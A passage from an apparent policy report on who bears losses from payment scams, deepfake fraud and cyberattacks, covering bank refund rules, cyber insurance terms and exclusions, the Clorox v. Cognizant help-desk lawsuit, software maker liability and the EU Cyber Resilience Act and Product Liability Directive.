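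Law firms disagree about whether courts are becoming more willing to make institutions protect their customers. National Law Review's *Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026) describes such a shift, but the dismissals suggest that any such shift has done little for people who sent the money themselves.

### The banks' objections

Banks warn that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. Britain has seen little sign of this so far, though few consumers there knew of its refund rule. False claims may be a greater risk with American wires, since a refund of $1.5 million would be far more tempting than one limited by Britain's £85,000 cap. A cap and an exception for gross negligence would reduce these risks, but the exception would bring back disputes about how careful each victim had been.

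Cost is a more serious objection to refunds, especially for small banks. One large refund could wipe out a credit union's annual profit. Bachman (2025) reports in *Banks Say Court's 'Novel' Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business* that banks told the court in the Citibank case that covering consumer wires could require costly changes or lead them to restrict access to wires. Supporters of refunds can reply that the loss already exists and now falls on people far less able to absorb it. That is an argument for insurance, but to justify liability as a way to prevent fraud, they also need to show that banks could stop enough of it. This is more plausible for repeated payments to a known mule account than for a single ordinary-looking transfer.

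The industry also argues, as Cozen O'Connor explains, that refund duties would cause delays and reversals in a system built for speed and finality. But a bank can refund its customer without reversing its payment to another bank, and Oetken's reading does not affect the interbank part of the wire. The delays would come from banks checking payments more carefully before sending them. Exempting payees whose accounts the bank has already verified would reduce the inconvenience to honest customers.

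### Proposals for change

The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democratic members of Congress introduced in 2024, is the clearest proposal to bring American law closer to Britain's. It would have extended the federal Act to consumers who were tricked into sending money, removed the exclusion for wires, and divided the cost of refunds between the sending and receiving institutions. It expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

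Bills introduced in 2025 are more modest. The TRAPS Act would create a federal task force on payment scams, and the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception Act would let state and local police spend certain federal grants on investigating fraud against older people. Neither would make banks refund deceived payers, and both will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Several states, including Florida, let banks delay suspicious payments by older or vulnerable customers. These laws protect banks that intervene, but generally do not make banks cover the loss if they fail to do so.

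### What the loss figures can show

Comparing losses with Britain's is a doubtful test of the American rule. Americans reported losing about $2.1 billion through bank transfers and payments in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. That is roughly $6 per person. UK Finance's revised figure for authorised push payment scams that year, £484 million, comes to about $9 per person. Taken literally, these figures would mean that people lose less where banks usually don't have to reimburse them.

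The comparison is unsound because the two countries count different things. UK Finance collects cases from banks, whose customers have to report a scam to get a refund. The FTC relies on voluntary complaints, and an American who expects no refund has less reason to file one. The agency estimated that all consumer fraud in 2023 cost between $23.7 billion and $158.3 billion after allowing for unreported cases, compared with about $10 billion reported. Its bank transfer figure can also include payments that a thief made.

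Americans also use different payment methods. Zelle's daily limits restrict how much a victim can lose at once, while many of the largest frauds use wires or cryptocurrency. Big companies such as Arup would fare much the same under either country's law, because Britain's refund rule does not cover them and Article 4A would usually leave them with the loss.

Complaint figures don't measure the rule's effect any better. According to Thoelcke, the CFPB received on average 1,317 per cent more complaints a month about domestic money transfers in 2025 than in the previous two years. This does not mean that losses grew fourteenfold, because complaints can multiply when people learn where to file them or when a company handles one incident badly.

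A better test would follow similar American payments before and after a change in who bears the loss. If the appeals court upholds Oetken's ruling, researchers could compare wire-transfer thefts at banks in New York with those at banks in states where courts still apply Article 4A. They would also need figures for Zelle and cryptocurrency, in case thieves switched to them. Banks would have to release records they now mostly keep private.

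## Cyber insurance terms as security rules

American law often leaves a company to bear the loss from an intrusion or a deceived employee, and many companies insure against it. A cyber policy typically pays for repairing systems, lost income, lawyers and sometimes a ransom. This gives insurers a reason to demand better security before they sell a policy. They did so after ransomware claims surged in 2020, and many clients complied because they could not otherwise get cover. It is less clear how many attacks this prevented. Insurers usually offer much less cover for deepfake fraud, and the most useful part of that cover may be a condition that staff check payment instructions by phone.

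### How an insurer can change a client's security

A company applying for cyber insurance first answers questions about its security. *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, by Bortnick and Meer, suggests that insurers ask whether multifactor authentication (MFA, a login that needs more than a password) protects email, servers and remote access, whether the company keeps backups offline, and how it prevents fraudulent transfers.

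The insurer can also scan the applicant's internet-facing systems from outside, much as an attacker would. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes how Marsh McLennan, the parent of a large insurance broker, tested this approach by comparing thousands of organisations that had suffered security incidents with others that had not. Fourteen of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents. But an outside scan cannot show whether a clerk phones a supplier before changing its bank details.

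After this assessment the insurer can refuse cover, require specific controls or charge more. It can also set a sublimit, a lower limit within the policy for one type of loss. Sublimits roughly fit Shavell's point that insurers tend to sell only partial cover when they cannot observe a client's precautions. An insurer can detect an unpatched server but has to rely on the client's own account of how it handles payments.

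An insurer that discovers a false answer can try to cancel the policy, even after a loss. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password in a ransomware attack on International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer. ICS told Travelers about the attack when it applied for cover, and said it had since improved its security. Travelers sold ICS a $1 million policy in April 2022, and ICS suffered another ransomware attack in May.

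Travelers sued that July. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that the chief executive of ICS had signed a statement saying the company used MFA for administrative access. According to the complaint, MFA protected only the firewall, not the server that the attackers reached. Travelers said it would never have issued the policy had it known this (Reed Smith, 2022). In August the two sides agreed to an order voiding the policy from the start.

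Because ICS agreed to the order, no court decided how inaccurate an answer must be to void a policy. The case gave other companies a reason to check their answers, but the threat of cancellation did not protect ICS's server. Travelers discovered the gap only when it investigated the attack. An insurer that can cancel a policy after a loss has less reason to pay for an inspection beforehand.

### The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2022

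Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more expensive from 2019. American insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, rose from roughly 45 per cent in 2019 to about two thirds in 2020 and 2021. It fell back to roughly 45 per cent in 2022. The figures below for premiums and policy counts come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, and exclude foreign insurers.

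| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25bn | 3.31m | $680 | about 45% |
| 2020 | $2.77bn | 4.02m | $690 | about two thirds |
| 2021 | $4.80bn | 3.75m | $1,280 | about two thirds |
| 2022 | $7.24bn | 3.91m | $1,850 | about 45% |

Higher prices can explain most of the fall in the loss ratio, so the fall is weak evidence that insurers' new security requirements worked. Multiplying the ratios by the premiums gives losses of about $1 billion in 2019 and a little over $3 billion in both 2021 and 2022, so losses seem to have stopped growing in 2022 but not to have fallen. These figures are rough, partly because insurers calculate loss ratios on premiums earned over the year, which lag behind sales.

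Even that was an improvement after two years of rapid growth, and the new requirements may have helped. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 controls that became minimum requirements for cover. They included MFA, tested backups, prompt software updates, staff training and endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for suspicious activity. A company that lacked any of them risked being refused cover, and some found it nearly impossible to buy insurance. Some insurers also lowered their limits for ransomware or made clients pay part of each ransom.

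Other events in 2022 affected insured and uninsured companies alike. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted several criminal gangs, and the threat of American sanctions made some victims less willing to pay. Ransom payments worldwide fell that year, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, then reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023. American insurers' loss ratio nevertheless stayed below 50 per cent until 2025. This is consistent with insured companies having become harder to attack, but premiums also remained much higher than in 2020, which lowers the ratio too.

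### Which controls go with fewer claims

Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of American claims and incident reports, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated a "signal strength",

*S = P(incident | no control) / P(incident | control)*.

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it.

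| Control | Signal strength | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Annual phishing tests on staff | 1.76 | 89% |
| MFA for remote access, administrators and critical data together | 1.44 | Not given |

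The top result depends on the 4 per cent of companies that did not enforce secure settings. They probably neglected much other security too, and Marsh McLennan examined each control without adjusting for the others. The MFA results show how this can mislead. Two of the three MFA questions scored about 0.85 on their own, so companies that answered "yes" had slightly more incidents than those that answered "no". MFA itself is unlikely to cause intrusions, so the probable reason is that large or frequently attacked companies adopt it first.

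These results are a reasonable guide to where an insurer should look, but they don't reliably show how many claims a new requirement would prevent. If the ratios were causal, requiring faster repairs would do more good than requiring secure settings, because three quarters of companies did not meet the seven-day standard.

A later Marsh McLennan study reports smaller differences. According to TechIntelPro, phishing-resistant MFA reduced the likelihood of a breach by 9 per cent compared with ordinary MFA. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood* reports that companies were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a material incident if they regularly rehearsed their response to an attack. Google's much better result for security keys is consistent with the first figure because it concerned targeted phishing rather than all breaches.

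### The sceptics

In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore asked whether insurers could do a regulator's job. They found little evidence that insurers improved clients' security before an attack, and thought competition discouraged demanding assessments because clients could move to a less demanding insurer. They saw more promise in the help insurers arrange after an attack.

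Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not improved security as expected. Josephine Wolff reached a similar conclusion in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022). She argued that insurers lacked the data to know which precautions worked, and that their willingness to cover ransoms could make the problem worse.

Much of this criticism concerns the years when cover was cheap and insurers competed to sell it. The later requirements show that insurers can demand more when cover is scarce. Wolff's complaint about data still applies, because Marsh McLennan's study was among the first to connect controls with claims, and it could not isolate the effect of any one control.

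Critics say insurance funds ransomware. Paying a ransom can cost an insurer less than rebuilding a network, but the money helps the gang attack someone else. In 2019 the insurer of Lake City, Florida, approved a ransom of about $460,000, of which the city paid only its $10,000 deductible. A member of the REvil gang said in a 2021 interview that insured companies were particularly attractive targets.

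In 2023, RUSI looked at this question again and found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay ransoms. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs et al., 2023) studied 481 attacks in the Netherlands and also found that insurance did not affect how often victims paid. But among victims who paid, the insured paid 2.8 times as much as the uninsured. Criminals may have found the policy and demanded more, or insured companies may have had more to lose.

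The same study found that victims with usable backups were about 27 times less likely to pay. An insurer that requires backups may therefore prevent some ransom payments while its policies increase others. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the share of its clients that paid fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 41 per cent in 2022. No one has worked out which of insurance's two effects is larger.

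Lawyers are part of the reason insurers lack data on which precautions fail. After an attack, a cyber insurer often refers the client to a law firm, which hires the technical investigators. This arrangement may keep their findings confidential if customers sue. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements or not to write a report. Because of this fear of liability, the client may repeat the mistake, and the insurer does not learn which precaution failed.

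*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling major claims that involve AI, and proposes a shared database of incidents. Clients would want protection against having the report used in court, and without that protection some might prefer an insurer that asks for less.

### Deepfake fraud between cyber and crime policies

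Cyber insurance may not cover money lost to a fake video call. Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* (2026) explains that these policies often pay only if the policyholder's network security fails. A deepfake can persuade an employee to send money without breaching any system, as at Arup, so the insurer may say that no covered event occurred. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes a similar threat, in which an employee joins a Teams call with what appears to be the chief executive of the parent company.

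The company may then claim on its crime policy, but two American appeal rulings show how such a claim can fail. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details. An email with a letter attached followed. An employee called the number on the letter, which belonged to the criminals, and Apache lost about $2.4 million after recoveries. Its policy covered losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The court held that the email was only incidental to the fraud, so the insurer owed nothing.

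In *Mississippi Silicon v. AXIS* (2021), a manufacturer had sent just over $1 million to criminals posing as a supplier. Its policy paid up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud, but only $100,000 for "social engineering fraud" (fraud by deceiving staff). The higher limit applied only if the transfer took place without the company's knowledge or consent. Employees had approved the payments, so the company got $100,000. Other courts have read differently worded policies more generously, but a company whose finance clerk follows instructions from a cloned voice would face the same arguments.

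Some insurers have tried to settle the matter with endorsements, clauses that amend a policy's standard wording. In March 2024 Coalition, an American cyber insurer, extended its cover for fraudulent transfer instructions to include those sent using "deepfakes or any other artificial intelligence technology". Alexandra Bretschneider, an insurance broker, sees no value in covering clients fooled by a human but not those fooled by a deepfake (Davis, in *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*).

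Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, describes cover that Coalition announced in December 2025 for deepfakes that damage a company's reputation. It pays for analysing the fake, getting it removed and managing publicity, but does not replace stolen money.

### A $2 million loss under a $250,000 sublimit

Suppose a company has a $5 million cyber policy with a $250,000 sublimit for payments by deceived staff. One condition of the policy is that staff make a call-back before acting on new payment instructions. A criminal clones the finance chief's voice, and a clerk sends $2 million to a new account.

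If the clerk did not call back, the insurer can refuse to pay and the company loses the full $2 million. Calling a number that the criminal supplied, as Apache's employee did, would not satisfy the condition. If the clerk called the right number but the criminals had taken over the line, the insurer pays $250,000, less any deductible, and the company bears at least $1.75 million. The $5 million limit does not apply, though it might have if an intruder had sent the money with a stolen login, depending on the policy's clause for that kind of theft.

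A proper call-back would normally expose the fraud, so a policy with this condition pays out mainly in unusual cases. The policy therefore compensates companies poorly, but it gives them a good reason to make the call. Suppose the company faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of this $2 million fraud, and a call-back would stop nine in ten attempts. The table shows the company's expected annual loss, ignoring premiums and deductibles.

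| Insurance for the fraud | Loss if staff don't call back | Loss if they do | Annual value of calling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| $250,000, no condition | $1,750 | $175 | $1,575 |
| $250,000, with call-back condition | $2,000 | $175 | $1,825 |
| $2 million, no condition | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 million, with call-back condition | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Unconditional full cover would remove the company's financial reason to make the call. If full cover depends on making the call, the company has more reason to call than it would without insurance. Insurers therefore don't need a low sublimit to make clients careful, provided the insurer can establish afterwards whether someone called. A low sublimit mainly limits what the insurer can lose.

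The example assumes that managers can make employees follow the rule, but even a well-run company could lose its cover because one frightened clerk skipped a step. An insurer could instead require the company's payment software to block a new payee until a second employee records a call. The insurer could verify this more easily, and a fraudster would find it harder to talk an employee into skipping the check.

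Davis says underwriters already ask about call-back procedures before they cover fraud in payments to suppliers. Woods, now a security researcher at Coalition, told Andrews that criminals need only about ten seconds of an executive's speech or a video to make a deepfake. Most companies cannot keep their leaders out of public view, so an insurer gains more by asking how the company checks payments.

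### Endorsements and exclusions for AI

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, read insurers' filings with state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses, a few expressly cover them, and most policies do not mention AI (summarised in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). A client whose policy does not mention AI might be covered, but is more likely to end up in a dispute.

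The most prominent exclusion is CG 40 47, an optional endorsement to general liability policies, which cover claims by other people for injury or damage. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, made the exclusion available in January 2026. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted it.

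CG 40 47 would hardly affect the $2 million fraud, because general liability insurance does not normally replace a company's own stolen money. It could matter more if an intruder used AI-written code to disable a factory's safety system and a visitor was hurt. The words "arising out of" do not clearly require the policyholder to be the one using the AI, so the insurer could argue that the attacker's use was enough to exclude the claim.

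The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies covering claims against directors and professionals, which includes, among other things, a company's failure to detect AI-generated content made by others. If shareholders sued the directors over a deepfake fraud, such a clause could leave the directors without cover. Davis reports that broad exclusions also appear in crime policies, where they could remove the cover that a deceived company needs most.

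Cyber insurance has moved the other way. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls it the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks, but warns that insurers are narrowing several other policies at once, which may leave a single event partly or wholly uncovered. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies mainly on public material rather than the contracts clients sign, so "covered" means that an insurer advertises the cover, not that it would pay a particular claim.

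Claims data offer little guidance on how to price these risks. The insurer Allianz says that few claims are labelled as AI-related and that most AI losses are recorded under cyber and other categories (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). This may matter less than it seems for deepfake fraud, because an insurer needs to know whether the client called back to verify the request, regardless of what software produced the voice.

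### State-backed attacks

Insurance policies have long excluded war because it can cause more damage than any insurer could cover. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that several governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, which excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a company far from any military conflict. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

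By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to rewrite their cyber policies. From 31 March 2023, new and renewed standalone policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that "significantly impair the ability of a state to function" or its security capabilities. Of the several versions of the clause in use, the strictest excludes every loss from a state's cyber operation, while others exclude only the most destructive attacks.

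A victim of the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state could lose its cover under the strictest clause. It would probably keep its cover under the narrower ones, because stealing data from a handful of organisations does not stop a country from functioning.

The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult when nobody knows who the attackers were. Under Lloyd's model clauses, the first test is whether the government of the country where the computers are has blamed another state for the attack. That government may take months to do so, or decide not to for diplomatic reasons. AI may make attribution harder if it lets a criminal gang carry out attacks that once required a state's resources.

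These exclusions do little to improve security, because hardly any company can deter a foreign intelligence service. They protect insurers from losses that might bankrupt them, and victims bear those losses unless a government pays.

### One flaw across many clients

An insurer can pay for a fire at one client's warehouse because most of its other clients have no fire that year. This does not work as well if they all use the same software. Suppose an insurer has *n* clients, each with probability *p* of losing *L* in a year, and that the correlation between any two clients' losses is *ρ*. The variance of total claims is

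*nL²p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]*.

An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million, expects claims of $100 million a year. If losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so claims will seldom exceed $130 million. A correlation of 0.01 between clients' losses raises the standard deviation to about $100 million. If one flaw let attackers into 2,000 clients at once, claims would reach $2 billion, more than 13 years of income for the insurer, which collects $150 million a year.

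Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The NAIC cites estimates that reinsurers received 50 to 65 per cent of global cyber premiums in 2022. The five largest reinsurers held about 62 per cent of that business. Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. But the only new cyber bond in the first half of 2026 raised $35 million, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*.

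AI could increase correlated losses by helping attackers find a flaw and exploit it at many companies before those companies can patch it. Trout and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. AI suppliers are another shared weakness. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so a fault at one could affect thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures at these suppliers from coverage for now, and that governments and new institutions help cover the largest risks.

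Still, unlike with a hurricane, an insurer can respond to a shared flaw by scanning all its clients when the flaw is discovered and telling the exposed ones to fix it. Tom Draper of Coalition, quoted in Dyson (2026), argues that insurers must search for weaknesses as thoroughly as attackers do or pay more in claims. In the same article, Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel says AI has so far affected claims mostly through better phishing emails and deepfakes, not mass exploitation of software.

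### Prices and security requirements in 2026

Cyber insurance has become cheaper since the ransomware surge. S&P Global (2025) reports that prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and have fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 they fell 4 per cent worldwide but were flat in the United States, according to the broker Marsh's index (Hemenway 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Dyson found steeper cuts in Britain earlier in the year, averaging 7 per cent and reaching 19 per cent for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Prices were still above their pre-2019 level.

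Competition has clearly weakened insurers' bargaining power, as Woods and Moore would expect, but there is less evidence that it has weakened security requirements. S&P Global Ratings says insurers still enforce strict requirements, and credits these with helping to keep the business profitable. It also says some insurers are broadening their cover to win clients. Insurers told Dyson they remain selective, though they have an interest in saying so. No public figures show whether insurers accept more applicants without basic controls now than they did in 2021.

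Claims data cannot settle the question. Reinsurance News reports that the American loss ratio rose by 4.3 points to 53 per cent in 2025, its first time above 50 per cent since the ransomware surge. Insurers may have accepted less secure clients, but an 8 per cent price cut with unchanged claims would have raised the ratio by about as much. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) also reports a rise in third-party claims. Many of these are likely to be privacy lawsuits, which MFA does not prevent.

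S&P Global Ratings expects cyber insurance prices to rise gradually, but says they could stay too low until heavy losses force insurers to raise them quickly and tighten their standards, as in 2021. Insurers would then be strictest just after a wave of attacks, when many clients had already suffered losses that better security might have prevented.

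## Liability of software makers and outsourced help desks

In August 2023 hackers broke into the network of Clorox, the American bleach maker. Clorox says they phoned its outsourced help desk, posed as an employee and asked for a password. It is suing the contractor, Cognizant, for $380 million, and in March 2026 a California judge let most of the case proceed. A company attacked through a flaw in its software usually has a weaker claim against the software's maker, because of licence terms and an old rule that restricts claims for financial losses. New European laws require makers to repair flaws and compensate some consumers, but do little to help businesses recover their losses. AI has made flaws so easy to find that the people who repair them cannot keep up.

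### Clorox v. Cognizant

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations call by call. From January 2023, Clorox's procedure required help-desk agents to direct callers who had lost a password to MyID, a tool that verified their identity and let them reset the password themselves. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox says it sent the new procedure to Cognizant, its help-desk contractor, in February and that Cognizant confirmed it was in place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025).

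On 11 August a caller asked the help desk to reset an employee's password for Okta, a login service. The agent suggested connecting to Clorox's private network first, but the caller claimed to have no password for that either. The agent reset both passwords without checking who was calling. During that day's calls, the help desk also reset the employee's MFA more than once and changed the phone number that received login codes. The hackers then used the same trick to take over the account of an employee in IT security, which gave them privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

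Clorox says repairs cost $49 million and that it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in business. Its insurers have paid it about $100 million. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists the claims against Cognizant as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence, and intentional misrepresentation. Cognizant blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". It told CRN that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help desk services, which it performed reasonably (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*).

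*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed. The contract, signed in 2013, capped damages and excluded indirect losses, with exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains that the judge declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage. The judge treated password and MFA resets as critical security work rather than routine administration. Clorox must still prove what happened and that it amounted to more than ordinary carelessness.

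### What would have stopped the caller

Nothing in the published allegations suggests that the caller used AI. The agents probably did not know the employee's voice, so the caller did not need to imitate it. A deepfake detector would have correctly classified an ordinary impostor's voice as human and let the call through. If the agents had insisted on MyID, both an ordinary impostor and a perfect voice clone should have failed.

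The fallback questions were weaker because a manager's name is often on LinkedIn and usernames tend to follow a pattern, so a well-prepared caller might have answered both. Calling the employee back on a number already on file would have been safer, as would using software that blocks a reset until the agent has completed the check. If Clorox could have set up such a block itself, Cognizant's complaint about its client's security has some merit.

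A cap on damages can leave a contractor with little reason to check callers. A help desk that handles 100,000 resets a year, with a proper check taking three minutes and labor costing $30 an hour, would spend $150,000 a year on checks. If the checks eliminate a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a $380 million loss, they prevent an expected loss of $380,000 a year. But if the contract limits the contractor's liability to $10 million, they save the contractor only $10,000 of that. A client can require the checks in the contract, as Clorox says it did, but cannot easily tell whether agents carry them out. An exception to the cap for gross negligence gives the contractor a reason to check callers even when the client isn't monitoring calls.

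### Why software makers seldom pay

Software licences usually limit damages to the price of the product or a year's fees. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company submitted a bid $1.95 million too low and blamed a bug in its bidding software. The Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence's limit on damages even though the maker already knew about the bug. In a later case available on Justia, a federal court capped a customer's damages at one year's subscription fees, except on its fraud claims.

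An exception for gross negligence in a limitation-of-liability clause does not always help the customer. Mayer Brown (2013) describes a case in which a developer stopped providing its services, and the court still enforced the limit because the parties had not meant the exception to cover a refusal to perform. A maker can also choose which state's law governs the contract, and ACC Docket's *Limitation-of-Liability Clauses in Commercial Contracting* advises companies that want to limit damages for gross negligence to choose a state that may permit it.

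A customer who sues for negligence instead faces the economic loss rule, which in many American states generally prevents people from recovering purely financial losses unless they also suffered an injury or damage to other property. If an attacker uses a software flaw to halt a factory without breaking anything, the owner's lost sales are purely financial. Courts want businesses to settle such risks in their contracts, and fear that one mistake could otherwise lead to almost unlimited claims. But a small company cannot negotiate with the maker of its operating system, and that maker is often the only party able to repair the flaw.

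*Delta v. CrowdStrike* tests both obstacles, although no attacker was involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta, an American airline, says the outage cost it about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim proceed. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that any damages would be no more than a few million dollars.

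### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies on regulators rather than lawsuits. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they reach the market, as Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

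The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same early deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Before these duties began, such disclosure was mostly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

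The maker must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. A customer who knows about an attack can disconnect a vulnerable device before a fix exists. Under Article 17, as reproduced by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the "mere act" of reporting does not increase a maker's liability. That should reduce the kind of legal caution that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found among companies investigating attacks, though a victim might still use the underlying facts in court.

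Central reporting also creates a risk, since a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to spies and criminals. Dozens of security experts warned the EU about this in a 2023 open letter. The final law lets national teams delay sharing a report on security grounds, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says the Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025.

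The EU has not substantially changed the Act since adopting it. A June 2025 correction dealt with obvious errors (Council of the EU, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2025). One part of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI Act amendments, would create a single entry point for incident reports under several laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council was still negotiating that part in June 2026.

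The Act would not have covered the alleged failure at Clorox's help desk, because a help desk is a service and the hackers did not need a flaw in a product. Its fines give makers a reason to improve their products, but the Act itself does not compensate victims of an attack, who have to recover their losses some other way.

### When a security flaw is a product defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and gives some victims a right to compensation. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Makers cannot exclude this liability in a licence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The Digital Omnibus proposals would not change the Directive.

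A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a security flaw is not automatically a defect. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding. They presume that a product was defective if its maker breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a breach of its rules could therefore help an injured person win.

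A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that it could have provided after the sale. It cannot reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the hacker. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an available update.

The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Loss caused by an attack on a defective product | Does the Directive cover it? |
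|---|---|
| An attacker disables a medical pump and a patient is injured | Yes |
| An attacker turns off a home's heating and the pipes burst | Yes |
| An attacker deletes family photographs, and recovering them costs money | Yes |
| A thief steals a login and takes €5,000 from a bank account | No, the loss is purely financial |
| An attacker deletes a shop's customer records | No, the data were for professional use |
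| An attacker halts a factory for a week | No, it is a business loss |

The losses Clorox claims would therefore fall outside the Directive even if a software flaw had caused them. European businesses still have to rely on contracts and national law. The exclusion keeps a maker's potential liability more predictable, but it leaves out most ransomware losses, so the Directive gives makers of business software little extra reason to prevent them.

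### American policy

In March 2023 President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. It called for legislation that would stop makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract, but would protect those that followed secure development practices. Congress has not passed such a law.

The Trump administration has loosened the security reporting rules for federal software suppliers. In June 2025 the president cancelled a plan to require suppliers to submit evidence of secure development for central checking. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest to their security practices and let each agency decide what to ask for.

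Suppliers can still face legal claims for misleading the government about security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws and misrepresented their security. The risk of such claims gives federal suppliers a reason to describe their products accurately, but it does not help a private company whose supplier made no promises about security.

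### AI systems that find and repair flaws

The technical alternative is to remove the flaws before anyone can exploit them. AI has become very good at finding them. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found.

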